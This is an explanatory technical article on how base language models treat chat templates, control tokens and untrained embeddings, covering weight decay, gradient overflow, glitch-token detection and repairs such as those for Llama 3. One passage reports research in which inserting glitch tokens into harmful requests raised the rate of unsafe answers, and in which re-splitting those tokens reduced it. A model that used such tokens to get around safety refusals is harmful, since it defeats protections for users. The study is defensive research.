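# How base language models respond to chat templates, control tokens and tool-call formats they were never trained on

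## Base models, chat templates and what "never seen in training" means

A base language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text only to predict how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as base models, which their developers then train further on conversations. The software around an assistant adds markup to each conversation to show who is speaking and where each message ends. Researchers often give base models the same markup, for instance to compare a base model with the assistant built from it on identical prompts. How the base model responds depends on whether, and in what form, that markup appeared in its training data. The common statement that a base model "has never seen" a chat format covers at least four different situations, and there is no reason to expect the same behaviour in all of them.

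### How text reaches the model

A language model receives text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each one with its token ID, which is its number in a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face, the company that maintains the widely used Transformers library for running language models, gives an example in *Tokenization in Transformers v5*. The tokenizer splits "hello world" into "hello" and " world" (the space belongs to the second piece) and looks up their IDs, 9906 and 1917. A last step adds one token for the beginning and one for the end, so the model receives 1, 9906, 1917, 2.

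A token can be part of a word. Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, so common words become one token and rarer words several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide by the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen models, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization".

Inside the model, each token ID selects one row of a large table of numbers, the embedding table $E$. The network receives token $i$ only as the row $E_i$, not as its spelling, so any connection between two tokens that look alike comes from training.

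Training on next-token prediction, usually called pre-training, is the first of the two main stages that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes for Meta's Llama 3. Developers convert a large multilingual collection of text into tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$, which include the table $E$, to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

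The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The row $E_i$ is used as an input only where token $i$ appears in the text. If a token never appears in the data, the model has no chance to learn what its row should mean. Such a token is called an *untrained token*.

Pre-training produces a *base model*. A *chat model* is a base model trained further on conversations so that it answers as an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* states, "All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". A causal LM is a model that predicts each token from the ones before it. A chat model's reply is therefore the continuation of a document that ends where the assistant's turn begins. Hugging Face warns that if the tokens marking the start of that turn are left out, even a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

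### One exchange in three layouts

A *chat template* is the fixed layout that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Most current templates rely on *control tokens*: vocabulary entries with their own IDs that mark structure rather than stand for text. Control tokens predate chat and have other uses, so a base model may already have been trained on some of them. For example, Qwen's developers put one after every document when they pack several documents into a single training sequence, so a Qwen base model has been trained on that token a very large number of times.

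A chat template comes with the chat model, so two chat models made from the same base model can use different templates. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which two teams made from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts tags around the user's messages, Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before every message, and each would do drastically worse with the other's format.

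The two templates that matter most here are ChatML (Chat Markup Language) and the Llama 3 template. OpenAI published ChatML in March 2023 along with API access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Earlier GPT models took unstructured text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo took a list of messages. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* adds that "under the hood" the input is still a sequence of tokens. Qwen's chat models also use ChatML. Meta designed a different template for Llama 3 and describes it in *Llama 3*, a page of prompt formats. The alternative to both is a *plain-text template*, which writes the speakers' names in ordinary characters, as in a printed interview.

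Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" and the assistant answers "Lima." All three layouts keep this text unchanged and differ only in the marks they put around it. The table describes those marks in words. Most of the ID numbers come from *Breaking the Block* (2025), a paper on tools for inspecting the internals of chat models, which lists IDs for the Llama and Qwen series.

| Place | ChatML (Qwen's IDs) | Llama 3 template | Plain text |
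|---|---|---|---|
| At the very start | nothing | begin-of-text token (128000) | nothing, or the model's usual start token |
| Before the question | turn-start token (151644), the word "user" (872), a line break | header-start token (128006), the word "user" (882), header-end token (128007), two line breaks | "User:" and a space |
| Between question and answer | turn-end token (151645), a line break, turn-start token (151644), the word "assistant" (77091), a line break | end-of-turn token (128009), header-start token (128006), the word "assistant" (78191), header-end token (128007), two line breaks | a line break, "Assistant:" and a space |
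| After the answer | turn-end token (151645) | end-of-turn token (128009) | a line break |

In the first two layouts, the *role tag*, the part that names the speaker, is an ordinary English word surrounded by control tokens. A base model will have seen the word "user" on many web pages in training, even if the control tokens around it are new. In Qwen's vocabulary, the control tokens come last. Byte-pair encoding yields 151,643 tokens, numbered from zero. The end-of-document token and the two ChatML markers then take numbers 151643 to 151645, which brings the total to the 151,646 that Qwen reports.

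Chat templates specify the exact text, including line breaks, which Meta states are part of the format. But different versions of a template can share a name. Microsoft's sample ChatML prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo has a line break before the marker that ends the system message (the opening message with general directions for the assistant), while Qwen's version of ChatML does not.

### The same characters, encoded two ways

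Control tokens also have a written form, so that people can read and write templates. The ChatML markers, for example, are short labels enclosed in vertical bars and angle brackets. When a tokenizer encounters those characters in text, it can either emit the single control token or encode the characters as ordinary text.

The programmer Simon Willison tried both on the tokenizer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that uses `<|assistant|>` to open the assistant's turn. With default settings, Willison (2024) got one ID for this marker, 32001. With the `split_special_tokens` option on, he got six: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The ID 29989 is the vertical bar, and 465 and 22137 together make up "assistant". PyTorch's *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data*, a tutorial for the fine-tuning library torchtune, shows the same behavior with Llama 2's start-of-text token, `<s>`. Its real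 ID is 1, but a user who types `<s>` into a prompt gets 529, 29879 and 29958, the IDs for `<`, `s` and `>`.

The model receives one vector at one position for the single ID, but six vectors at six positions for the spelled-out version, all of them trained on ordinary text. Nothing in the network's design links ID 32001 to the six-token sequence. The two can still look identical on screen, because a tokenizer can decode both into the same characters.

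Whether a model receives a control token whole or as regular text often depends on a default that the user never checked. Transformers keeps the token whole by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*. PyTorch's torchtune does the opposite in its code for one kind of tokenizer, encoding any such string as regular text. The training library MaxText has the same default as torchtune, but a second setting converts every matching string into its control token. A researcher who pastes one template into two of these tools may therefore run two different experiments on the same base model. The prompt string alone doesn't show which experiment was run, so readers also need the token IDs, or at least the tokenizer settings.

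Whether a chat marker is an untrained token depends on the model's vocabulary as well as the settings. Meta lists no ChatML markers among Llama 3's special tokens, so ChatML typed into a Llama 3 model is ordinary text. Llama 2's chat template marks the user's message with `[INST]` tags, and according to PyTorch the opening tag splits into three everyday tokens, 518, 25580 and 29962. Only the tokens for the start and end of the whole sequence have reserved IDs in Llama 2. Llama 3 replaced all of these tags with control tokens. The base version of Llama 2 therefore has almost no chat tokens that could be untrained, whereas for the base version of Llama 3 this is the first thing to check.

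### Four meanings of "never seen"

Meta's page for Llama 3 gives the base model and the chat model (Llama 3 Instruct) separate prompt layouts. The base layout is just the begin-of-text token followed by the text, with no roles or turns. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the page for the next release, keeps this division and describes the base layout as the simplest way to prompt, in which the user starts with some text and the model continues it. PyTorch explains that the base model has a different layout because it has not yet had instruction training and "the extra special tokens are untrained", and recommends the base layout to anyone who runs Llama 3 Base without fine-tuning it first. The tokens for headers and turns are in the base model's vocabulary, so the software accepts a chat prompt without an error, but they are *untrained tokens*, which the model never learned anything about.

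PyTorch did not train Llama 3, but a second source supports its account. A developer who released a repaired copy of the base model, *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, reports that the weights for the two header tokens and the end-of-turn token were zero in the original. PyTorch's sentence is only about the "extra" tokens. The begin-of-text and end-of-text tokens were presumably trained, since the first is part of the layout recommended for the base model and Meta notes that only base models generate the second.

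An *absent string*, by contrast, reaches the model as ordinary, well-trained tokens in an order that never occurred in the training data. ChatML for GPT-2 is about as safe an example as one can find without searching a training set. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and called ChatML "a new format" in March 2023, so the syntax that Rickard (2023) copied out the next day in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* could hardly have been on the web four years earlier. This is an inference from dates, and it works only for old models. For a model with newer data, someone has to search the data.

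Chat templates soon appeared on the web because developers needed to learn the format. Microsoft's page contains a complete ChatML prompt inside a line of Python code, Hugging Face's guide prints several conversations with all their markers, and Qwen's guide includes a long one. In tutorials and source code like these, the template is a quoted string with an explanation before it and more code after it. Training on such pages gives a base model evidence of how the markers look and what people write near them, but much weaker evidence that a reply should follow when a prompt ends with the markers for an assistant's turn. Whether a particular base model trained on these pages depends on what its developers collected and filtered out.

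A *taught format* is one that developers deliberately include in the late training of a base model. The base model of Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, went through mid-training, a late stage of next-token prediction on selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 6 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage came from two collections of instructions with answers. For one collection, the developers compared formatting options, including ChatML markers, in small training experiments and chose to join the messages with blank lines. So Olmo 3 Base learned a plain-text conversational layout before it was turned into a chat model.

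These labels apply to a particular format in a particular encoding, so one model can fall under several at once. For example, Meta's sample prompts for Llama 3.1 give December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, nine months after ChatML became public and some months before Meta released the Llama 3 template. ChatML is therefore quite plausibly a quoted string for the base model. Llama's own header marks are probably an absent string if a tokenizer spells them out. If it encodes them as control tokens, they are untrained tokens, assuming 3.1 followed Llama 3 in this. The base model may therefore have learned more about a competitor's template than about the one its own chat version uses.

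Tokenizer settings also affect what the model learns during training. If the developers' software encodes every marker it finds in web pages as ordinary text, many tutorials about a template will teach the model the spelled-out string without training the control token. If the software converts matching strings into control tokens, the same tutorials do train the control token, but on quotations of the template. Developers seldom publish this detail.

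A token can also change category partway through training. If developers first add chat tokens to the data at mid-training, those tokens are untrained in checkpoints from before that stage but not in later ones, and either kind of checkpoint could reasonably be called a base model. The label on a download page helps little in telling them apart. Qwen writes that its Qwen3 Base models "do not know the predefined chat template", which could mean that the chat tokens were untrained, that the template never appeared in the training data, or that it appeared in a few thousand quoted examples that the team did not count as knowledge.

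## What an untrained control token does inside the model

Even if a base model's chat tokens never occurred in its training data, as the first of those readings holds, the model stores numbers for them, and training changes some of those numbers. The standard equations show how, at least for a transformer (the usual design of language models) without bias terms, the constants that some networks add at each layer. This result is derived rather than found by experiment, though measurements on published models now support several of its steps.

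### The output row

Besides its input row $E_i$ in the embedding table, each vocabulary entry has an output row $u_i$, which is for prediction. At every position the network computes a final vector, the hidden state $h$, and gives each token the score $z_i = u_i \cdot h$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to token $i$'s output row is $(p_i - y_i)\,h$, where $p_i$ is the token's predicted probability, $h$ is the current hidden state, and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ comes next and 0 otherwise. Training moves an ordinary token's row towards the hidden states that precede the token and away from the others. For an untrained token, $y_i$ is always 0, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes its row by $-\eta\, p_i h$, which moves it away from the current hidden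 state. Hidden states differ from position to position but have a component in common, and the updates add up along it. As the token's score falls, $p_i$ falls too, and the updates shrink.

The output row of an "untrained" token gets a lot of training, all of which teaches the model never to emit the token. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a study of vocabulary entries that appear rarely or never in training data, describes the same process. The output rows of all such tokens move away from the model's mean output vector, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting probabilities at around $10^{-7}$, or one occurrence per ten million generated tokens on average.

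A model can also be familiar with a token as input but almost never output it. AI21's Jamba model has a start-of-text token that was clearly present in its training data, but Land and Bartolo could not get its probability above roughly $10^{-8}$. The model had processed the token many times as input but had presumably never been trained to predict it.

### The input row

An untrained token never enters the network during training, so the gradient on its input row is exactly zero at every step. Many models store input and output rows separately ("untied" embeddings), and there only weight decay still acts on the input row. This is a rule that shrinks parameters slightly at each step so that they don't grow too large. With decay coefficient $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$, the row after $T$ steps is

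$$E_i^{(T)} = E_i^{(0)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda).$$

With a constant learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, the row has 5% of its original length. After 500,000 steps, it has about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ of its original length, which is zero for most purposes. Real schedules lower the learning rate over time, so the sum of the learning rates matters more than the number of steps.

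Liu and colleagues checked this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. They found 251 input rows with a length below $10^{-6}$, and none of those 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. Every token that occurred in the sample had a row of ordinary length, between 0.11 and 0.60. Of the 251 tiny rows, 250 had lengths between $3.23 \times 10^{-12}$ and $3.50 \times 10^{-12}$, which is close to the length expected from the model's published learning-rate schedule for a row that only decays, and such a narrow cluster would be hard to explain any other way.

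What happens to an untrained token's embedding row depends on weight decay settings that developers don't always publish. Land and Bartolo found that the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models apply decay only to weights in use at that step, so unused rows stay at a low but non-zero length. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, while version 1.7 did, which shrank unused rows to near zero. OLMo 2 dropped decay on embeddings again. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the decay "overshoots the mark" for embeddings in general and makes them too small. An untrained token in OLMo 2 presumably still has the random vector it started with.

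Other models use one table for both input and output ("tied" embeddings). An untrained token's row still receives the output-side updates, which keep it at an ordinary length. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 repositories of open models for near-zero rows that ordinary tokenization can reach. They found them in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. A tied row is still not a useful input, because its direction comes entirely from updates that make the token less likely to be predicted. Every other untrained token gets the same kind of updates, so the markers that open and close a turn may have very similar embeddings.

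### A zero vector in the first layer

What does a transformer do with an input row that has shrunk to zero? Each layer first normalises the vector at every position. The common method, RMSNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot w,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, $w$ is a learned scale for each entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (usually $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-6}$) that prevents division by zero. If $x$ is zero, the result is zero.

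Attention, the step in which positions exchange information, then multiplies the normalised vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all of which are zero here. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones to set how much information the position takes from each. A zero query gives every comparison the same score, so the untrained token spreads its attention evenly over everything up to and including itself, and receives the plain average of the value vectors.

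Later tokens in turn compare their queries with the untrained token's zero key and always get a score of 0. This does not mean that they ignore it. If the other positions have scores $s_j$, the untrained token gets the share

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

of the attention. Its value vector is zero, so it adds nothing, but its share is lost to the real words, whose contribution shrinks accordingly.

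The untrained token's position starts out empty, but after the first layer it holds an average of the preceding text. Later tokens can attend to that average from the second layer onwards, but it only roughly reflects the conversation so far and contains nothing that marks the end of a turn.

In the Llama 3 template, the token that ends a turn comes directly before the token that opens the next header. When both are untrained, the network has almost no way to tell which is which. Suppose twelve tokens precede the pair, and let $S$ be the sum of their value vectors. The end-of-turn position receives $S/13$ and the header position receives $S/14$. These vectors have the same direction and differ by 7% in length, and the next normalisation removes most of that difference. Only their positions in the sequence still distinguish the two tokens.

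If an untrained token's vector is exactly zero and the token comes first in the sequence, attention has no earlier tokens to average, so the vector stays zero through every attention layer. It also stays zero through the feed-forward layers if these have no biases. All output scores are then zero, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. A begin-of-text token in front of the untrained one prevents this.

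If the model has bias terms, the untrained token's query equals the bias, so its attention need not be uniform. Attention can also be non-uniform when the token's vector is small but not zero, because normalisation can scale it back up. The next table continues the numerical example, assuming that the row's entries started at a typical size of 0.02 and that $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$. For an ordinary token, a typical entry after normalisation is near 1, before the learned scale $w$ is applied.

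| Training steps | Typical entry of the row | Typical entry after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| 500,000 | 0.000000006 | 0.000002 |

The row that decayed for 100,000 steps still reaches the attention layer at almost a third of the normal strength. It is still the random vector from the start of training, so the network processes the token like a word with an arbitrary meaning. The token has its own query and key, attends arbitrarily to some positions more than others, and passes on a meaningless value vector. Only the longer decay produces the near-zero behaviour.

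Random vectors also affect a model's output. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted freshly drawn random vectors, matched in size to the models' real embeddings, into the inputs of several models. Attention had to handle positions unlike any in training, and the probabilities for the first few generated tokens became more even, an effect that faded as the answer grew longer. Some of the tests used base models with ChatML, where the format had lowered accuracy. Random vectors before the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 34.4% to 61.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but lowered the 7B model from 23.3% to 9.3% on AIME24, a harder set. Those vectors were added to prompts and were not chat tokens, but the results give reason to expect that a random control token will change the output in a direction that is hard to predict.

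### Why gradients become large

The same normalisation causes problems during fine-tuning. Its derivative at $x = 0$ is $w/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so it multiplies backpropagated gradients by about 316 if $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$ and by 1,000 if it is $10^{-6}$. For an ordinary row with entries around 0.02, the factor is about 50. One normalisation therefore makes the gradient perhaps 6 to 20 times larger than usual, which is not enough to make training fail. Training can fail if the vector stays near zero for many layers, because the factors multiply.

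A near-zero input vector rarely produces very large gradients in a transformer, because the first attention layer fills its position with the average of earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues shrank one input vector in the middle of a sequence from normal length to $10^{-30}$, and the largest gradient stayed between 56 and 98 throughout. When the shrunken vector came first, with no begin-of-text token before it, the gradient grew in inverse proportion to the vector's length.

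Many recent open models replace some or all attention layers with a running summary of the text, which each token reads through a gate computed from that token alone. If the token's vector is zero, the gate closes and the token receives nothing from the context. Its vector then stays near zero from layer to layer, and in some of these models Liu and colleagues measured gradients more than 30 orders of magnitude above normal. Standard training software squares the gradients to compute their overall size, and any entry above $1.84 \times 10^{19}$ overflows to infinity. The software then divides all gradients by infinity, so the model learns nothing from the whole batch, and no error message appears.

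Chat tokens can set this off. Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, a hybrid of this kind from the Chinese company Moonshot, has near-zero input rows for its user and end-of-turn markers. A role marker at the start of a sequence gave a gradient of $2.1 \times 10^7$, which is below the overflow limit but large enough that the software scales the rest of the update down to almost nothing. Further along in the sequence, the gradient was 207. Liu and colleagues propose limiting the embedding table's gradients separately from the rest of the network's, which takes three lines of code and brings a near-zero row back into the safe range in one step.

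### Finding such tokens, and repairing them

Chat markers are untrained by design in a base model, but researchers first noticed the effects of undertrained tokens by accident. A *glitch token* is a vocabulary entry that makes a model behave strangely, for instance by being unable to repeat it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". Developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, so a string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but rare in the model's training text. The GPT-2 vocabulary contains pieces of usernames for this reason, and later models that reused it with other training data have more such tokens than GPT-2 itself.

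Land and Bartolo turned the search for these tokens into a routine method. They first set aside "unreachable" tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text: decoding the ID and encoding the result gives something else. Then they rank the remaining tokens by an indicator that needs only the model's weights. For untied models it is the length of the input row. For tied models they take a few entries that are certainly unused, average their output rows, and measure how closely each other row points in the same direction:

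$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert},$$

where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the average unused row. A value near 0 suggests an untrained token. Both indicators are direct consequences of the derivation above.

The last step tests the model's behaviour on the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. Three repetitive prompts make the candidate token the obvious continuation, for example by describing a device that repeats its input exactly. The prompts use no chat template, so they also suit base models. If the token's probability stays below 1% in all three, it counts as confirmed undertrained.

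Land and Bartolo could check the indicators against actual token counts for OLMo v1.7, because its developers supplied counts of every token in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, not just for the rarest tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens had already found 175 of these, so it missed about one in twelve.

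"Fishing for Magikarp" confirmed that 556 of 2,540 tested tokens were under-trained in Llama 3 8B, and 462 in the 70B version. Many of these are scraps of code or text, such as "krvldkf", and have nothing to do with chat. A token's official status as a control token doesn't establish whether it was trained. Some special tokens expected to be untrained, such as the mask token, had appeared in the training data, probably because a tokenizer converted quotations of them in code and guides into the real IDs. The quickest check for a chat token in a particular base model is therefore the length of its input embedding, though a normal length doesn't show that the token was trained if the model has tied embeddings or was trained without weight decay on them.

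Recent repair work mostly concerns chat models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and replaces each glitch token in the input with a sequence of normally working tokens that spells the same characters. Across ten models, this repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.7% for the best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, and 58.4% for editing the tokens' embeddings. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative split, so this method cannot repair them.

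Their definition is much wider than Land and Bartolo's. It includes any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of, which gives 22,026 glitch tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many of those must be well-trained words whose letters the model can't count. The safety result is more relevant here, because an odd token in a prompt can evidently change whether a model refuses. When harmful requests had glitch tokens inserted, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, and re-splitting the tokens lowered this to 6.1%.

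The same kind of repair for a chat marker would be to spell it out in ordinary characters. Whether the model then treats those characters as a turn boundary depends on its training data.

### Llama 3 8B Base

The base version of Llama 3 8B made the problem widely known. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* notes that the zero weights of its chat tokens "might cause NaN gradients". NaN ("not a number") is what a computer returns for an undefined calculation, and once it gets into the weights the model is ruined. *Finetune Llama 3* (2024), a post by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, goes further and says that anyone who uses the chat template with the base model will get NaN gradients.

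The two pages disagree on how many tokens are affected. The repaired copy fixes three, while Unsloth counted 287 untrained ones. Unsloth names the three chat tokens and 251 entries that Meta reserved for later use. The other 33 are presumably ordinary strings that never appeared in the training data. The pages also disagree on whether the rows are zero. Unsloth gives values around $10^{-23}$ and attributes them to bfloat16, the number format of the weights. But bfloat16 can store an exact zero, so weight decay seems the better explanation. At the rates in the worked example, an entry would fall from 0.02 to $10^{-23}$ in about 1.6 million steps, though Meta's real settings may have been different.

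Both repairs replace the untrained rows with an average row. The repaired copy averages the first 128,000 rows of each table. Unsloth divides by the number of trained rows instead, correctly objecting that a plain average is biased because it counts untrained rows that add nothing to the sum. The bias makes little difference here, since including all 287 untrained rows would make the average only 0.2% too short, and the repaired copy's cutoff already leaves out the special tokens.

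Some of the NaNs blamed on untrained tokens probably had other causes, but it is hard to say how many. The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a token with a near-zero embedding is harmless in mid-sequence and dangerous in first place. Unsloth mentions that the Llama 3 tokenizer did not add the begin-of-text token at the time, so a home-made chat format could easily have put a header token first. This would explain the reports, but some evidence points the other way. Unsloth saw "virtually no difference" with and without the begin-of-text token, although it does not say whether that test involved the chat template. Liu and colleagues saw no overflow in nine models when they used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the embedding table frozen. A user also reported NaNs in the bug report *NaN during llama3 finetuning* with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, whose chat tokens are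 trained, and Unsloth's repair did not help.

Replacing the untrained rows with the average row prepares the model for training on conversations but does not by itself enable it to take part in one. The repaired tokens all get the same input vector, so the model still can't tell the start of a header from the end of a turn until fine-tuning separates them. On the output side, each repaired token's score is now the average of the other tokens' scores, so its probability is at most the average probability (by Jensen's inequality), here 1 in 128,000. In the talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3*, Han (2024), one of Unsloth's founders, recommends using the chat template only with the chat model. Anyone who needs to train the base model with these tokens can also unfreeze the embedding table and the output rows so that they train with the rest of the model.

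### Laguna's random vectors

The AI company Poolside gave its two Laguna models special tokens for the assistant's turns, reasoning and tool calls. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), these tokens received random vectors before pre-training, which "remain unaltered" until mid-training, when the model first sees conversations in this format. If that is literally true, the training software must have exempted these vectors from weight decay.

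Mid-training from the random vectors succeeded in the smaller model, XS.2, which has 33 billion parameters, but led to gradient spikes and dead experts in M.1, which has 226 billion. Both models contain experts, which are sub-networks that each process the tokens a router sends them, and a dead expert no longer receives any. Poolside attributes the problems to the mismatch between the special tokens' vectors and the regular ones but does not explain why only M.1 had them. Size may not be the reason, since the two models also differ in their attention layers, learning-rate schedule and routing, and M.1 had already been unstable during pre-training.

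In M.1's pre-training, padding tokens, which fill unused space in a batch, made up about 5% of the training data. They all reached the router with the same vector, and the router sent them all to the same expert. Chat markers appear in every conversation, so a strange vector shared by all copies of a marker could overload an expert in a similar way. Poolside does not draw this connection, and chat markers, unlike padding, take in information from the surrounding text.

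To fix this, Poolside first set each special token's vector to the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell it. The marker that opens a reasoning block, for example, started as the mean of three word pieces. Poolside then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. It reports that this gave the most stable training and the fewest formatting errors in tool calls from the start, but publishes no error rates. Averaging has a clear advantage over the Llama 3 repair because it gives markers with different spellings different vectors and starts each one near words related to its function. Olmo 3's developers avoided the issue in mid-training with their plain-text layout.

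### Turn boundaries and stopping

Researchers who give a base model a chat prompt full of untrained tokens are usually not fine-tuning it, so gradients don't matter. The model still generates text, but it can't use the tokens as markup. A capable model may well infer from the role words and line breaks in the Llama 3 layout that the prompt is a dialogue. But the positions that should separate the speakers represent a blend of the earlier text if the tokens' embedding rows are near zero, or an arbitrary word if the rows are random. If the model answers sensibly, it does so because of the words in the prompt.

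The more predictable failure is that the model doesn't stop. Chat software usually ends a reply when the model emits the end-of-turn token, which the base model has learned never to emit. Liu and colleagues had four models with near-zero tokens write 16,384 tokens of Mongolian and Telugu, the languages many of those near-zero tokens belong to, and none of the near-zero tokens appeared. After a base model finishes its answer, it therefore keeps going, perhaps with another question or an unrelated document, until it produces the end-of-text token it learned in pre-training or reaches the length limit. Han describes the same endless generation in fine-tuned models whose training accidentally left the stop token out of the loss.

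## What base models do with an unfamiliar template written in ordinary text

When a template is written in ordinary text, the base model has a trained vector for every token, and only the arrangement is new. The usual explanation of its response is that it continues the prompt as if it were part of a document. It might follow a question on its own with another question, as on an exam sheet, but the label "User:" before the question makes the text look more like a dialogue, in which an answer would come next.

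*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) argues that a base model given a dialogue between a user and an assistant still predicts text, and that the dialogue conditions its predictions as evidence conditions a probability. The paper does not claim that the idea is new. It cites a 2021 experiment that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

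### A sum over document types

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put the idea into a formula. They wanted to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $d$ for the type of document. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(y \mid x, d)\, p(d \mid x), \qquad p(d \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid d)\, p(d)}{\sum_{d'} p(x \mid d')\, p(d')}.$$

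Each document type has its own prediction for the continuation, and the model's output is the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each type is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues write an integral over "latent concepts", which becomes this weighted average if the list of types is finite. The claim is that training on varied documents makes a network's output behave roughly as if the network stored such a list, although it doesn't.

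The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose exam sheets and dialogues are the only kinds of document, and the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?", either alone or between "User:" and "Assistant:".

| | Exam sheet | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of this type, given the bare question | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that an answer comes next | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance that this type has the two labels around a question | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
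| Weight of this type, given the question with labels | 0.004 | 0.996 |

For the bare question, the probability of an answer is $0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95 = 0.14$. Adding the labels raises it to about 0.95, because they are 2,000 times as common in the type of document where an answer usually follows as in the other type. The prompt still contains no instruction to answer, and the labels add no information about Peru.

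Suppose the labels were replaced with newly invented marks that have a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in either type of document. These equal probabilities cancel, so the weights stay at 0.90 and 0.10, and the probability of an answer stays at 0.14. On this account, novelty alone does not change the weights. A template changes them only through parts that are more common in some documents than in others, and in most chat templates those parts are the English words "user" and "assistant".

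Markup that appears on the web as a quotation can also shift weight to an unhelpful type of document. For example, a third type, programming tutorials, might have a weight of only 0.0001 given the bare question. If one tutorial in a thousand contains the ChatML markers, compared with one in a billion of the other documents, the markers raise the weight of "tutorial" to 99%. A tutorial may well continue with a sample answer, but it could just as naturally continue with a closing quotation mark and more code.

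Xie and colleagues proved that inference of this kind can succeed even when the prompt as a whole resembles no training document. Their prompts join unrelated examples with a delimiter such as a line break, so that a sentence about Einstein's nationality runs straight into one about Gandhi's. As the number of examples grows, the weight concentrates on the right concept $\theta^*$ if, for every other concept $\theta$,

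$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up how strongly each of the $k$ tokens in an example favours the right concept, on average. The right side contains the errors from the example's abrupt start and from the delimiter, which don't grow with the example's length. Odd markup therefore adds a fixed error per example, which enough ordinary content can outweigh. That error can be large, though, because the delimiter error includes the term $2\ln(c_2/c_1)$, where $c_1$ is a lower limit on the delimiter's probability under the right concept and $c_2$ is an upper limit under the wrong ones. If $c_2$ is 1,000 times $c_1$, each example has to favour the right concept by a factor of more than a million before the guarantee applies.

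This suggests that a long conversation in an unfamiliar format should be easier for a base model than a single short question, which gives the model the least help with the format.

### What the account leaves open

The formula is undefined for a prompt that no document type could produce, because $p(d \mid x)$ is then zero divided by zero. A real network still returns probabilities for such a prompt, but they depend on how it extrapolates, and no training example has corrected them. Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the model fits its training data perfectly and that every token is possible under the right concept. An untrained control token violates the second assumption. A string of ordinary tokens that never occurred together is a milder case, but the account is still at its weakest for such strings.

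The document-type explanation is also very flexible, because once a reply is known, one can usually think of a document that would continue that way. Predicting the reply in advance would require knowing how much weight the model gives each document type, and nobody can read those weights off a real model. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a formal theory on the same idea, with a hidden task behind each document, and defines how ambiguous a prompt leaves the task. But the distribution of tasks is "inaccessible" in that theory too.

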